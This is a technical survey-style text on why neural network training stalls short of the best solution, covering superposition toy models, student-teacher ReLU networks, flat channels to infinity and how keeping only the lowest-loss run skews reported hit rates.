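Training can stall in further ways when a network has separate input and output weights. Such networks matter for the experiments in which a small network learns to imitate a known one. The simplest of them computes a sum of terms aσ(w·x), one for each hidden neuron, where w is a vector of input weights, a is an output weight and σ is a fixed function such as the ReLU.

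A network at a critical point can be enlarged by replacing one neuron, whose output weight is a, with two copies that keep its input weights and have output weights γa and (1 − γ)a. The copies' contributions add up to the original neuron's for every γ, so the network's output and loss do not change. Fukumizu and Amari showed in 2000 that the larger network is also at a critical point, so varying γ produces a line of critical points. Most points on such lines are saddles, but some stretches can be local minima, and a training run that ends in one has two neurons computing what one could.

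In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one to five hidden neurons on a function of two variables and measured how often runs ended with duplicate neurons. Between 10 and 30 per cent did in networks without biases, but almost none did when the networks had biases. Adding biases to the two-feature network likewise turns a local minimum into a saddle. A stalled run in a simplified network without biases is therefore weak evidence that the full network would stall in the same place.

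Martinelli and colleagues also found valleys in which the loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, while some weights grow without limit. In these channels, the input weights of two neurons become more and more alike and their output weights grow large with opposite signs. With a single input x, the pair computes something like

[σ((w + ε)x) − σ((w − ε)x)] / 2ε

As ε shrinks, this approaches xσ′(wx), where σ′ is the slope of σ. No pair of neurons with finite weights can compute that function exactly. If the task requires that function, a smaller ε always gives a lower loss. Halving ε doubles the output weights and cuts the excess loss by three quarters.

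A substantial share of runs from random starting weights entered such channels on every task that Martinelli and colleagues tried. These runs had losses similar to those at ordinary local minima, so a channel is not necessarily a bad place to end. In one example with four weights, the best possible solution lies infinitely far along a channel. The lowest loss is a limit that no run can reach, so even the best of many runs will end slightly above it.

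Ordinary training also stops early in a channel. As ε shrinks, the valley becomes flatter along its length, but the curvature across it grows in proportion to 1/ε². Gradient descent with step size s becomes unstable once the curvature exceeds 2/s, so ε cannot fall much below a value proportional to √s. Making the step size 100 times smaller allows ε to become about ten times smaller. The run appears to have reached a flat minimum, but where it stops depends on the step size.

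Most of these experiments used smooth functions instead of the ReLU. With a ReLU and a limited dataset, the loss has sharp creases where training can get stuck before it gets far along a channel. Martinelli and colleagues constructed one ReLU example with unlimited data, which shows that such channels can exist but not how common they are. The toy model of superposition cannot form this kind of channel, which requires two neurons with nearly equal input weights and opposite output weights, because it uses the same matrix for both sets of weights.

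### Tests for a stalled run

Researchers can distinguish these cases by examining the final weights. The most informative quantity after the gradient is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures in a set of perpendicular directions, positive where the loss curves upwards and negative where it curves downwards.

| Where the run stopped | Gradient | Curvature | After a small push and more training |
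|---|---|---|---|
| Local minimum | Zero | Positive, apart from symmetries and other flat directions | Returns to the same loss |
| Saddle | Close to zero | Negative in at least one direction | Moves away, slowly at first, to a lower loss |
| Slope with no critical point nearby | Small but not zero | Can have either sign | Continues downhill |
| Channel | Small and shrinking | Nearly zero along the channel, large and growing across it | Returns to the channel; some weights keep growing |

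A dead unit produces zero eigenvalues because small changes to its bias leave it dead and have no effect. The test correctly shows that training is stuck, but it does not show that a better configuration exists further away. To find that out, a researcher has to raise the bias until the output becomes positive again or start from another seed.

Martinelli and colleagues used a push of this kind to test lines of duplicate neurons. In one network, they moved the weights by 10⁻⁷ along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue and continued training. When γ was between 0 and 1, the weights returned to the line. Outside this range, they moved away and ended at other minima. All the points on the line had the same loss, so comparing losses could not have shown which points were stable.

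They counted a run as in a channel only if it met three conditions: the overall size of the weights exceeded 1,000, two neurons had almost parallel input weights, and more than 90 per cent of the current change in the weights came from the neurons involved. These thresholds suit their networks and their very precise training method. A run with a larger step size could stop in a channel long before its weights became that large.

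Two practical problems can make the tests misleading. Random batches keep the measured gradient above zero even at a minimum, so researchers need to compute it on a large fixed set of inputs. The ReLU also creates creases where the second derivatives do not exist. Chen and colleagues found that the curvature at the squares in the six-feature network depends on the side from which it is measured.

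The two-feature network has an even more misleading crease at the configuration [1, 0]. Most software sets the slope of the ReLU at exactly zero to zero, so it computes a gradient of zero there. But at p = 0.1, the loss falls when w₂ moves slightly in either direction. A positive push leads to the trap at (1, 1)/√2 and a negative one to the global minimum near [1, −1], so testing only one direction would reveal only one of these outcomes.

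## How often superposition models miss the optimum

Neubauer and Assis trained 4,000 networks with six features and two hidden dimensions, enough to show how strongly the outcome depends on initialization. They used ten sparsity levels S from 0.426 to 1. Every input has at least one feature equal to 1, and each of the others is 0 with probability S and otherwise 1. At each level they trained 200 seeds from each of two kinds of initialization. One was the hexagon with vectors of length √2 and biases of −1, which makes no errors at S = 1. The other was a square with random noise. Each run took 20,000 steps on a fixed set of 1,024 examples. Every step used the full-batch gradient, so no batch noise could push a network out of a poor configuration.

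### Hexagons that training seldom finds

At S = 1 the hexagon is certainly optimal, because its loss is zero and no loss can be lower. At the other levels, the best known configurations are those with the lowest loss in these runs.

| Sparsity S | Inputs with exactly one active feature | Lowest-loss configurations found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.964 to 1 | 83 to 100% | Hexagons |
| 0.938 | 73% | Pentagon with mirror symmetry |
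| 0.892 | 56% | Pentagons and four-sided polygons |
| 0.811 | 35% | Various four-sided polygons |
| 0.671 | 14% | Triangles and four-sided polygons, with up to two negative biases |
| 0.426 | 1% | Pentagons with all biases positive |

Runs that started at a noisy square seldom reached a hexagon, even where hexagons had the lowest loss. Neubauer and Assis plotted the share of each polygon over the course of training but gave no percentages in the text. At S = 0.993, none of the 200 runs from noisy squares can have reached a hexagon, since the lowest-loss run ended as a pentagon, with the sixth feature's vector close to zero.

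Such a network outputs a constant for the sixth feature. That feature is active in 17 per cent of inputs, so even the best constant leaves a squared error of about 0.17 × 0.83, or 0.14. The hexagon makes errors only when two or more features are active, and its total loss at this sparsity is about 0.08. So none of the 200 runs reached the hexagon. If each run had more than a 1.5 per cent chance of reaching it, the probability of seeing no hexagons in 200 runs would be below 5 per cent. Reporting only the best of the 200 runs would have shown a pentagon, and a researcher who had not calculated the hexagon's loss could have mistaken the pentagon for the optimum.

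This hit rate applies to one training procedure, with a step size of 0.005. In a few extra runs with a step size of 0.05, hexagons turned up more often. The starting biases probably matter too, because Neubauer and Assis drew them at random and some units were dead from the start. If all biases start at zero, every output is positive when its own feature is the only active one, so no unit starts dead. This change could therefore give a much higher hit rate with the same loss function.

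Each dead unit contributes more to the loss as features become more frequent, which supports the view of Neubauer and Assis that dead units explain most of the excess loss. At S = 0.426, each feature is active in 64.5 per cent of inputs, and a dead unit has a squared error of 1 on each of those inputs. Their loss values are averaged over the six outputs, so one dead unit contributes 0.645/6, or about 0.11. One run from a noisy square ended with three dead units, so its loss must have been at least 0.32. The best runs reached a little above 0.15, and a network that ignored its input and always returned each feature's average would have a loss of 0.23.

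Which start looks better also depends on when training stops. After about 500 steps at low sparsity, some runs from noisy squares had a lower loss than those from the hexagon. By the end, the runs from the hexagon were generally close to the best known loss, and only the best runs from noisy squares were in the same range.

### Same polygon, different loss

Counting polygons is an imperfect way to count the runs that reach the optimum. At S = 0.892, the loss varied more among networks with the same polygon than between pentagons and four-sided polygons. At S = 0.811, the best and worst of the runs that started from noisy squares were both four-sided. The number of corners does not reflect the biases or the lengths of the vectors, and a sixth vector inside the outline does not count as a corner.

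That may be why Neubauer and Assis describe the best solutions at S = 0.426 as pentagons in one place and as a hexagon with positive biases in another. They also found a triangle that uses one hidden dimension for a single feature and the other dimension for the remaining five, with nearly the same loss. Runs seemed to get stuck at this solution when one bias started relatively large. A run that ends at the triangle instead of the hexagon would count as a failure if the hit rate were based on shape, but as a success if it were based on loss with a reasonable tolerance.

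Neubauer and Assis also grouped networks that gave similar outputs on all 64 possible inputs. At S = 0.671, the groups differed mainly in the number of negative biases. This method comes closer to comparing configurations than counting corners does, but two networks that differ only in their feature labels would look different unless someone matched the features first.

Within each sparsity level, networks with a lower loss tended to have a higher estimated λ, so their weights were more tightly constrained, like the hexagon's compared with the pentagon's. λ describes the immediate surroundings of a minimum, while the hit rate depends on the whole basin of attraction, including starting points far from the minimum, so a higher λ does not imply that good configurations are rare.

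### Two hexagons for two kinds of input

Neubauer and Assis remark that their hexagon differs from the lowest-loss solution that Chen and colleagues analysed. They quote Chen's explanation that the earlier classification left their hexagon out because it lies on a boundary where the loss formula changes form. Chen and colleagues did not miss the global minimum, because the two hexagons are optimal for different inputs.

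Let x be the value of the single active feature, which is always 1 in the binary data and uniformly random in the other. The hexagon with length √2 and bias −1 returns ReLU(2x − 1) for the active feature and zero for the rest. At x = 1 this is exact. For x below 1/2 the output is zero and the error is x, and for x above 1/2 the error is 1 − x. The average squared error is

∫₀^½ x² dx + ∫_½^1 (1 − x)² dx = 1/24 + 1/24 = 1/12

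or about 0.083. The formula of Chen and colleagues has its minimum among hexagons at a length of about 1.32 and a bias of about −0.62. This hexagon returns ReLU(1.74x − 0.62) for the active feature, so it responds to values down to 0.35 instead of 0.5. In exchange, its two neighbours give false signals when x is above 0.71. On uniform inputs the trade is worth it, and the loss is 0.048. At x = 1 the active feature comes out as 1.13 and each neighbour as 0.25, which gives a squared error of 0.145.

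| Hexagon | Length | Bias | Loss when x is always 1 | Loss when x is uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neubauer and Assis | 1.41 | −1 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1.32 | −0.62 | 0.145 | 0.048 |

On uniform inputs, the first hexagon is not a critical point. Raising all six biases from −1 to −0.9 lowers its loss from 0.083 to 0.062, so gradient descent would move away from it. The hit rate for one of the two hexagons is therefore weak evidence about the hit rate for the other.

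In the binary case with one active feature, a regular hexagon makes no errors at any vector length l of √2 or more, as long as the bias is 1 − l². For example, a hexagon with length √3 and bias −2 does as well as the one in the table. A researcher who accepted only vectors of length √2 at S = 1 would therefore reject equally good networks. Runs from noisy squares seldom reached the optimum, even though hexagons of many sizes attain it.

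### Recurrent networks that recall delayed inputs

Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, counted outcomes in a different kind of toy model. A recurrent network carries its hidden numbers from one time step to the next. In the simplest version, the network receives one number xₜ at each step and computes

hₜ = w xₜ + A hₜ₋₁

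where h has two dimensions, w is a vector and A is a 2 × 2 matrix. The output is the dot product of h with a readout vector. The task is to return the input from k steps ago.

An input that arrived s steps ago contributes to h along the vector Aˢw. The network has to keep the k + 1 most recent inputs apart, but with only two hidden dimensions their vectors must overlap. In a purely linear network, the best arrangement is a spiral in which the vectors turn and shrink with age. A ReLU on the output allows a better arrangement for sparse inputs, because inputs that are not yet due can lie on the side where the readout is negative, and the ReLU removes them. A third version also has a ReLU in the recurrence.

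For each version, Sharma and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of twelve combinations of delay and sparsity (36,000 in all) and counted how many had the expected geometry. The figure of "roughly 8% to 54%" in the survey by Shi and colleagues comes from these counts. The table gives the range over sparsities of 0.9, 0.97 and 0.99.

| Delay k | Linear | ReLU on the output | ReLU on output and recurrence |
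|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.5–30.8% | 20.6–31.7% | 26.8–31.4% |
| 3 | 18.2–21.0% | 32.8–41.3% | 13.8–18.8% |
| 5 | 16.0–19.4% | 45.3–53.5% | 8.2–10.3% |
| 7 | 11.4–14.3% | 41.5–47.1% | 12.3–15.6% |

These percentages are based on the shape of the solution and ignore the loss, so they don't measure how often training reached the optimum. A linear network passes if the spectral radius of A, the factor by which old inputs eventually shrink at each step, is between 0.5 and 1 and the vectors turn by 5 to 180 degrees over the delay. For a network with a ReLU on the output, the radius condition is the same, but the vectors must turn by more than 180 degrees. Neither test includes the readout, so a network with separate readout weights could pass while returning the wrong input. For the third version, the readout must be positive for the input that is due and below 0.1 for the others.

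The criteria also reject some of the best networks. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained 100 networks with a ReLU on the output at each setting and plotted the one with the lowest loss. At delays of 2 and 3 and the same three sparsities, all six plotted networks would have failed the test because their spectral radii, between 0.35 and 0.47, were below 0.5. So the low shares for this version at short delays may come partly from the threshold rather than from failures of training. The true hit rate could be above or below the reported share.

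Even so, the counts show that outcomes vary widely between seeds. In the linear version, the share of networks that reach the optimum falls as the delay grows, and Sharma and colleagues observed that many converge to an oscillating solution that is better than the baseline but not optimal. They normally trained for only 1,000 batches, so some of the networks that failed may have been on a plateau that they would have left with longer training.

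Sharma and colleagues ranked networks by the final value of a running average of training loss, in which each new batch had a weight of 1 per cent. For most figures they plotted the network with the lowest value. For their main result on sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks at each of 200 sparsity levels with a delay of 7 and averaged the geometry of the best 50. In this top 5 per cent, the angle that the vectors span jumped from about 90 to about 270 degrees as inputs became sparser. At high sparsity and the same delay, more than 40 per cent of networks passed the geometric test, so the result there probably doesn't depend on a few lucky runs.

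### Why larger networks may vary less

Two hidden dimensions may be an unusually hard case. Henighan and colleagues found training much more consistent with more than three, but did not publish a measurement of the difference. The reason may be geometric. With one hidden dimension, a vector can reverse only by passing through zero, which traps the two-feature network. With two, it can rotate, but the vectors sit in a fixed order around a circle. A vector can reach a better position in that order only by passing over a neighbour or shrinking through the centre, and either route can raise the loss. With three dimensions, it can go around the neighbour.

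Networks with more hidden dimensions can still miss the optimum. Sharma and colleagues also trained 1,000 recurrent networks with 100 hidden dimensions on 75 features and a delay of 2. In some of them, the average readout for the features that were due was negative, so the ReLU cut off much of the signal the network was supposed to return, and the loss was higher. The researchers suspected that the ReLU also blocked the gradient, as it does in a dead unit. When they replaced it with a leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of negative values through, no network failed in this way.

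Large networks trained from different seeds can also give similar results without being optimal. Suppose that training handles each feature correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. With five features, 59 per cent of runs handle every feature correctly, and the fraction of correct features varies between runs with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. With 10,000 features, practically no run handles every feature correctly, yet the standard deviation is only 0.3 points. Real features are not independent, so these numbers are only an illustration.

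The networks trained by Guo and colleagues agreed closely across ten seeds, but their theory doesn't let us tell whether those runs reached the minimum. It assumes that all represented features have vectors of the same length, and it treats the interference between them as Gaussian noise, which overestimates how much gets past the ReLU. When the hidden layer was wide enough to represent every feature, trained networks had a slightly lower loss than the theory predicted, so the predicted loss is not a lower bound at the sizes they trained. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the networks' finite size and expect it to vanish in the limit of many features and many active features. How far the trained networks were from the true minimum is unknown.

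## How often networks trained on a known target miss it

Hit rates in toy models of superposition are uncertain partly because researchers often don't know the true lowest loss. Student–teacher experiments remove much of this uncertainty. A researcher fixes the weights of a small teacher network and trains a student network to reproduce its outputs. A student with at least as many neurons as the teacher can copy it exactly, so the lowest possible loss is zero. A run that ends clearly above zero has stalled.

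In the simplest version, the teacher's output is the sum of ReLU(v·x) over its k neurons, where x is the input and v is each neuron's fixed weight vector. The student has n neurons of the same form, with trainable weight vectors w. The inputs are normally distributed, so the expected loss and its gradient have exact formulas. Training therefore needs no dataset and has no batch noise.

### Students the same size as their teachers

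Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used teachers whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. For every pair of sizes up to 20 neurons, with the student at least as large as the teacher, they trained 1,000 students from random starting weights until the gradient was almost exactly zero. No run ended with a loss between 0.001 and 0.01, so successes and failures were easy to separate.

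| Neurons in the teacher | Stalled runs, student of equal size | Stalled runs, one spare neuron | Stalled runs, two or more spare neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | None | None |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | None |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | None |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | None |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | None |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% | None |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | None |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | Not tested |
| 20 | 94% | Not tested | Not tested |

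When the student is the same size as the teacher, the share of runs that reach the global minimum falls from 99.7 per cent with six neurons to about 5 per cent with 20. With fewer than six neurons, every run seemed to reach it. A researcher who tried only very small networks would have concluded that training reliably finds the teacher.

The stalled runs are easy to overlook because their loss is low. It averages 0.033 with 20 neurons, whereas a network that always returned the teacher's average output would have a loss of 3.4. A typical stalled student therefore reproduces about 99 per cent of the variation in the teacher's output. It counts as a failure only because the researcher knows that a loss of zero is possible.

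In the three stalled runs with six neurons, five student neurons each nearly copied a different teacher neuron, and the sixth pointed away from the remaining one. Reversing a neuron's weight vector changes the sign of its input z. Because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, this flips the sign of the first term and leaves the second unchanged. A student with five exact copies and one reversed copy would therefore be wrong only by a linear term, and its loss would be 0.5.

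The other neurons can supply most of that linear term. In the stalled runs, each of these five neurons had a weight of 0.31 along the direction of the missing teacher neuron, and the reversed one had −0.60. The six weights add up to 0.94, close to the teacher's 1, and the loss is only 0.025. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, attribute the neuron's staying reversed to this compensation. Once the others have adjusted, the gradient no longer turns it back.

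Huang and colleagues also explain why stalled runs have only certain losses. They used equations for the overlaps between weight vectors to follow training from 10,000 random starts. The final losses clustered at separate levels, each corresponding to a particular number of reversed neurons, and these levels matched the values the team calculated. The theory predicts the stalled configurations as well as the global minimum, but the team used simulation to find the share of runs at each level.

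### How a computer certifies a local minimum

A run that stops with a tiny gradient could still be on a plateau. Safran and Shamir ruled this out with a proof that a computer can check for each stopping point. It uses three numbers: an upper bound ε on the size of the gradient, the smallest curvature λ, and an upper bound B on how quickly the curvature changes nearby. If the weights move a distance t in any direction, the loss changes by at least

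−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

For very small t, the first term dominates and the loss might fall slightly. At a somewhat larger distance r, the curvature term can outweigh the other two. The loss is then higher everywhere on a sphere of radius r than at its centre. The lowest point on or inside the sphere therefore can't be on its surface, so it must be a local minimum.

The computer must also check that this minimum isn't global. For the stalled runs with six neurons, λ is at least 0.0047 and r is about 10⁻⁷. The loss at the centre is 0.025, and it cannot fall to zero within a distance of r.

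Rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic could invalidate a proof, so Safran and Shamir bounded them with exact arithmetic. They grouped stopping points that differed only by relabelling and tried to certify one from each group. The check failed for less than 1 per cent of runs with 20-neuron students and teachers, and for at most 2.4 per cent at any other pair of sizes. Almost all the runs in the table that missed the target therefore ended at true local minima, where longer training would not have helped.

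The proof extends to other teachers. In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen weight vectors are nearly perpendicular and have similar lengths, so almost all teachers with random weights also produce local minima.

### Why spare neurons usually help

One spare neuron cut the failure rate for 12-neuron teachers from 58.5 to 0.3 per cent. It helped much less with larger teachers, but Safran and Shamir found no local minima with two or more spare neurons. Huang and colleagues saw the same trend for a 17-neuron teacher. Two spare neurons made the higher loss levels much rarer, and most runs ended with a loss near zero.

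According to Huang and colleagues, extra neurons make the simplest local minima unstable, but minima with more reversed neurons can survive. This may explain a jump in Safran and Shamir's results for students with one spare neuron. The average loss of stalled runs fell to 0.016 as teachers grew to 12 neurons, then rose to 0.038 at 13, probably because a different kind of local minimum became the most common.

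For networks with one input and one output, *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) gives a lower bound on how much an extra neuron raises the chance that the starting weights are very close to a global minimum. In sufficiently wide networks, every added neuron raises this chance. This is only indirect evidence about how often training reaches a global minimum, because most successful runs start far from one.

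A teacher can produce local minima even when the student has spare neurons. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved that one teacher does so for students of any width from three neurons up. This teacher has two inputs and three neurons, with weight vectors at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. The researchers first certified a local minimum for a three-neuron student, much as Safran and Shamir did. They then showed that splitting one of the student's neurons into any number of duplicates, which share its output weight, still leaves the student at a local minimum.

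This does not contradict the rates in the table. Safran and Shamir's teachers have perpendicular weight vectors, while two of the three-neuron teacher's weight vectors are 150 degrees apart. The proof also establishes that local minima exist but not how often training reaches them, and Zimmermann and colleagues state that it implies nothing about a particular training method. Even for perpendicular teachers, 1,000 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent.

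Zimmermann and colleagues also found that such minima disappear when the network is given a skip connection, a trainable linear function of the input that is added directly to the output. This connection can supply the linear term that a reversed neuron gets wrong, so the other neurons no longer have to compensate. Their proof covers teachers whose weight vectors all lie in one plane and whose output weights are positive. If the student is at least as wide as such a teacher, every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss.

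The signs of the teacher's output weights also matter. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) examines students and teachers with two ReLU neurons each. When the teacher's weight vectors were perpendicular and its output weights had the same sign, every run reached the global minimum. With opposite signs, some runs stalled at every angle tested. Adding slowly changing biases didn't free them, although biases do free stalled runs in the two-feature superposition network. The rates in the table therefore apply to a particular family of teachers and a particular training procedure.

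### Wider networks that stall more often

Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020) proved in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* that, with some data and starting weights, the probability that training stalls can approach 1 as the network gets wider.

Their network has one input x, and each neuron computes ReLU(ax + b). The output is therefore a series of straight segments joined at kinks, with each neuron adding a kink at x = −b/a. Popular software starts all biases at zero by default, which puts every kink at x = 0. The network begins as two straight lines that meet there, and training has to move some kinks to positions among the data points to fit a curve.

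Holzmüller and Steinwart give an example with six data points:

| x | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

On each side of zero, the best straight line is y = 0, so a network whose kinks all stay between −1 and 1 can do no better than return zero for every point, which gives a loss of 1. Six neurons are enough to reach a loss of zero.

The kinks stay near zero because the output weights change faster than the biases. In a network with m neurons, the output weights quickly bring the two lines to their best slopes. The best lines pass through the origin, so the biases hardly need to change, and each moves by only about m^(−3/2). A kink's distance from zero is the size of its bias divided by the size of its input weight. The smallest of m random input weights is typically around 1/m, so the kink that moves furthest travels about m^(−1/2).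 As m grows, the probability that any kink reaches a data point falls at nearly the same rate.

Holzmüller and Steinwart checked this with 10,000 simulated runs for each width and saw the predicted decline even in small networks. They measured the share of runs in which a kink reached a data point. This doesn't guarantee success, so the true hit rate is no higher than that share. The proof requires a small step size, a gap in the data around zero and best-fitting lines that pass almost exactly through the origin. When they shifted all the targets upwards, the decline did not continue in wide networks, although small networks with a small shift behaved much as before.

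Safran and Shamir's extra neurons start with new random directions, whereas each extra neuron here adds another kink in the same place. Random starting biases would spread the kinks out and could raise the hit rate here, but they probably lowered it in Neubauer and Assis's superposition networks.

### Counting matches on modular addition

When several configurations have the same lowest loss, a run can reach that loss without matching a particular derivation. Tian (2024) studied this in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* for modular addition, where a network receives two numbers and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by d. The networks had 512 hidden neurons that squared their inputs instead of applying a ReLU.

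Tian constructed solutions with zero loss out of pieces. Each piece uses four or six neurons and handles one frequency, a wave pattern over the numbers from 0 to d − 1. For odd d there are (d − 1)/2 frequencies. After training, Tian split the weights by frequency and checked whether each piece matched a construction, allowing a difference of up to 10 per cent of the weights' overall size.

Tian reports that about 95 per cent of the solutions matched, where each solution is one piece of a trained network. The experiment trained only 15 networks, using five seeds for each of d = 23, 71 and 127, and each network had between 11 and 63 pieces. If each piece had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, 57 per cent of networks with 11 pieces would match completely, and only 4 per cent of those with 63. The true shares could be higher because failures may cluster in a few networks. At d = 23,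 the number of unexplained pieces varied between seeds by as much as its average, which suggests some clustering.

The match rate is still strong evidence about training, because Tian examined all the networks, not just those with the lowest loss. It also fits the pattern for spare neurons, since one of the constructions needs only 2d neurons (46 for d = 23 and 254 for d = 127) and every network had at least twice that many.

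Several of Tian's other constructions also reach zero loss, but training never produced them. One memorises every pair of numbers, which takes d² neurons, or 529 for d = 23, so it could not fit in a network with 512. Networks with 1,024 neurons had room for it at d = 23 and still learned pieces with four or six neurons. Tian argues that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours solutions with fewer neurons. Nobody could have predicted this result from the loss alone, because it is zero for all of these solutions.

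### Students smaller than their teachers

A student with fewer neurons than its teacher cannot reach zero loss, so researchers have to derive the optimum. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* for teachers with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 and output weights of 1. The student's output weights are trainable. Most of their results are for neurons that use erf, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of the ReLU.

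Each student neuron can copy one teacher neuron or stand in for a group. Şimşek and colleagues proved that the best stand-in for m teacher neurons points equally in all their directions, has a weight vector of length 1/√(2m − 1) and has an output weight of m. Its loss is

L(m) = (2/π)[m·arcsin(1/2) − m²·arcsin(1/(2m))]

The loss when one student neuron averages m teacher neurons is zero for m = 1, where the student neuron is an exact copy, 0.0232 for m = 2 and 0.0406 for m = 3. Ignoring a single teacher neuron would add 0.333 to the loss. Averaging works well because erf is close to a straight line for small inputs, so a neuron with small input weights and a large output weight can reproduce most of the combined output of several neurons.

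A configuration's total loss is the sum of its groups' losses. Two student neurons can divide four teacher neurons into two pairs, with a loss of 2 × 0.0232 = 0.0464. If one student neuron instead copies a single teacher neuron and the other averages the remaining three, the loss is 0.0406. Şimşek and colleagues proved that the second pattern is best in general, with all but one of the student neurons copying a teacher neuron and the last averaging the rest.

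The proof compares only these copy-average configurations, which are all critical points. Other critical points exist, and the proof does not rule out that one of them has a lower loss. Şimşek and colleagues conjecture that the best copy-average configuration is the global minimum when the student is small enough relative to the teacher.

In their main experiment, they then trained students from 20 seeds for each pair of student and teacher sizes, using a numerical method that closely approximates gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Every run ended with a gradient of almost zero. For students with 8, 12 or 16 neurons, the result depended on the ratio of the student's size to the teacher's.

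| Student size divided by teacher size | Where the runs ended | Configuration with the lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.46 | All at the best copy-average configuration | Copy-average |
| About 0.46 to 0.6 | Some at copy-average, the others at perturbed copies | Copy-average |
| About 0.6 to 0.75 | All at perturbed copies | Copy-average |
| Above about 0.75 | All at perturbed copies | Perturbed copies |

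In the perturbed copies, every student neuron approximately copies a different teacher neuron, and no student neuron specialises in averaging the rest. The deviations from exact copying greatly reduce the loss. With eight student neurons and nine teacher neurons, exact copies would have a loss of 0.333, but the trained networks reached a loss below 0.0232, which is the loss of the best copy-average configuration.

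Below a ratio of 0.46, the derivation correctly predicts the result of every run. For each pair of sizes, 20 successes in 20 runs are good evidence that training reaches the predicted result at least about 86 per cent of the time. Between 0.46 and 0.6, the best of the 20 runs matches the derivation, but others end at a higher loss. Şimşek and colleagues plotted the final loss of all 20 seeds for several examples, so readers can see both outcomes.

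Between 0.6 and 0.75, the derived configuration has a lower loss than any of the 20 runs, so choosing the best run cannot produce a match. The derivation is still correct for copy-average configurations, but it does not correctly predict the result of training in this range.

Above 0.75, the runs again miss the derived configuration, but they reach a lower loss because the derivation left out a better candidate. Şimşek and colleagues also calculated the curvature at the derived configuration for teachers with one, two or three more neurons than the student. The configuration changed from a minimum to a saddle as both networks grew, which explains why training moves away from it. A hit rate of zero therefore has different causes above and below 0.75, and comparing the losses distinguishes them.

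The course of training partly explains why small students succeed. When the teacher had 64 neurons and the student had two, four or eight, all the student neurons first moved towards the average of all the teacher neurons. Then all but one of them each copied a single teacher neuron, while the last continued to average the remaining teacher neurons. When the student had eight neurons and the teacher nine, each student neuron instead settled near a different teacher neuron.

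Şimşek and colleagues found similar configurations with the ReLU, but the evidence about typical runs is weaker because they excluded seeds that did not converge and showed the lowest-loss configuration from the rest. For a student with four neurons, this configuration resembled perturbed copies when the teacher had five neurons and the copy-average pattern when the teacher had eight or 16. They had no exact formula for the best ReLU configuration, so they had to estimate the optimum from the selected runs.

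## What keeping the lowest-loss run does to the numbers

A student network with 20 neurons copies its teacher perfectly in only about 5 per cent of runs. If a researcher trains 100 such students and keeps the one with the lowest loss, it will be a perfect copy 99 times out of 100. How much this selection changes the reported results depends on the success rate, the number of runs and the rule for discarding runs.

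### From the hit rate to the best run

Let q be the hit rate. One run misses the derived optimum with probability 1 − q, so N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. If the derived optimum is the global minimum, any hit has the lowest loss and becomes the selected run. The chance that the best run is a hit is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N

The table applies this formula to the approximate hit rates that Safran and Shamir measured for students of the same size as their teachers.

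| Neurons | Single run | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.7% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 12 | 41% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 5% | 40% | 99% |

A graph of the best of 100 runs would show success at every network size, even though single runs fail more and more often as the networks grow.

For a 95 per cent chance that at least one of ten runs reaches the lowest-loss configuration, each run's chance of reaching it, q, has to be about 26 per cent. With 100 runs, q has to be about 3 per cent, and with 1,000 runs about 0.3 per cent. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each panel of one figure, so the lowest-loss configuration would usually have appeared there even if only three runs in 1,000 reach it.

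Extra runs make a match weaker evidence about training. A match in the best of ten runs would have a probability below 5 per cent if the hit rate q were below 0.5 per cent. For the best of 1,000, the same is true only if q is below 0.005 per cent. Above these thresholds, a match gives almost no further information about q. With ten runs, a hit rate of 50 per cent produces a match 99.9 per cent of the time, and a hit rate of 90 per cent does so practically always.

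The formula also assumes that q is the same for every run, which can fail when all the runs share one random dataset. Suppose half of all datasets give a hit rate of 50 per cent and the other half never give a hit. The average hit rate is 25 per cent, for which the formula gives a 94 per cent chance of at least one hit in ten runs. The true chance is 50 per cent, because all ten runs fail together on a bad dataset.

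Researchers often train the same number of runs at every setting, even though the hit rate may change between settings. Cordeiro de Amorim (2026), in *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, criticises this habit in data clustering. The k-means++ algorithm groups data points around centres, and the local minimum it reaches depends on its random choice of starting centres. Researchers commonly keep the best of 10, 20 or 100 restarts, whatever the dataset. On a hard dataset this may be too few, which makes k-means++ look worse than it is and a rival method look better.

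Keeping the best of a fixed number of runs could produce a false transition in a toy model. Suppose one configuration stays optimal across a range of sparsity, while the share of runs that find it falls from 50 to 5 per cent. The best of ten runs will have this configuration 99.9 per cent of the time at the first rate and 40 per cent at the second, so the optimum appears to change. Elhage and colleagues guarded against this error in their five-feature experiment by plotting the losses of both arrangements, which cross.

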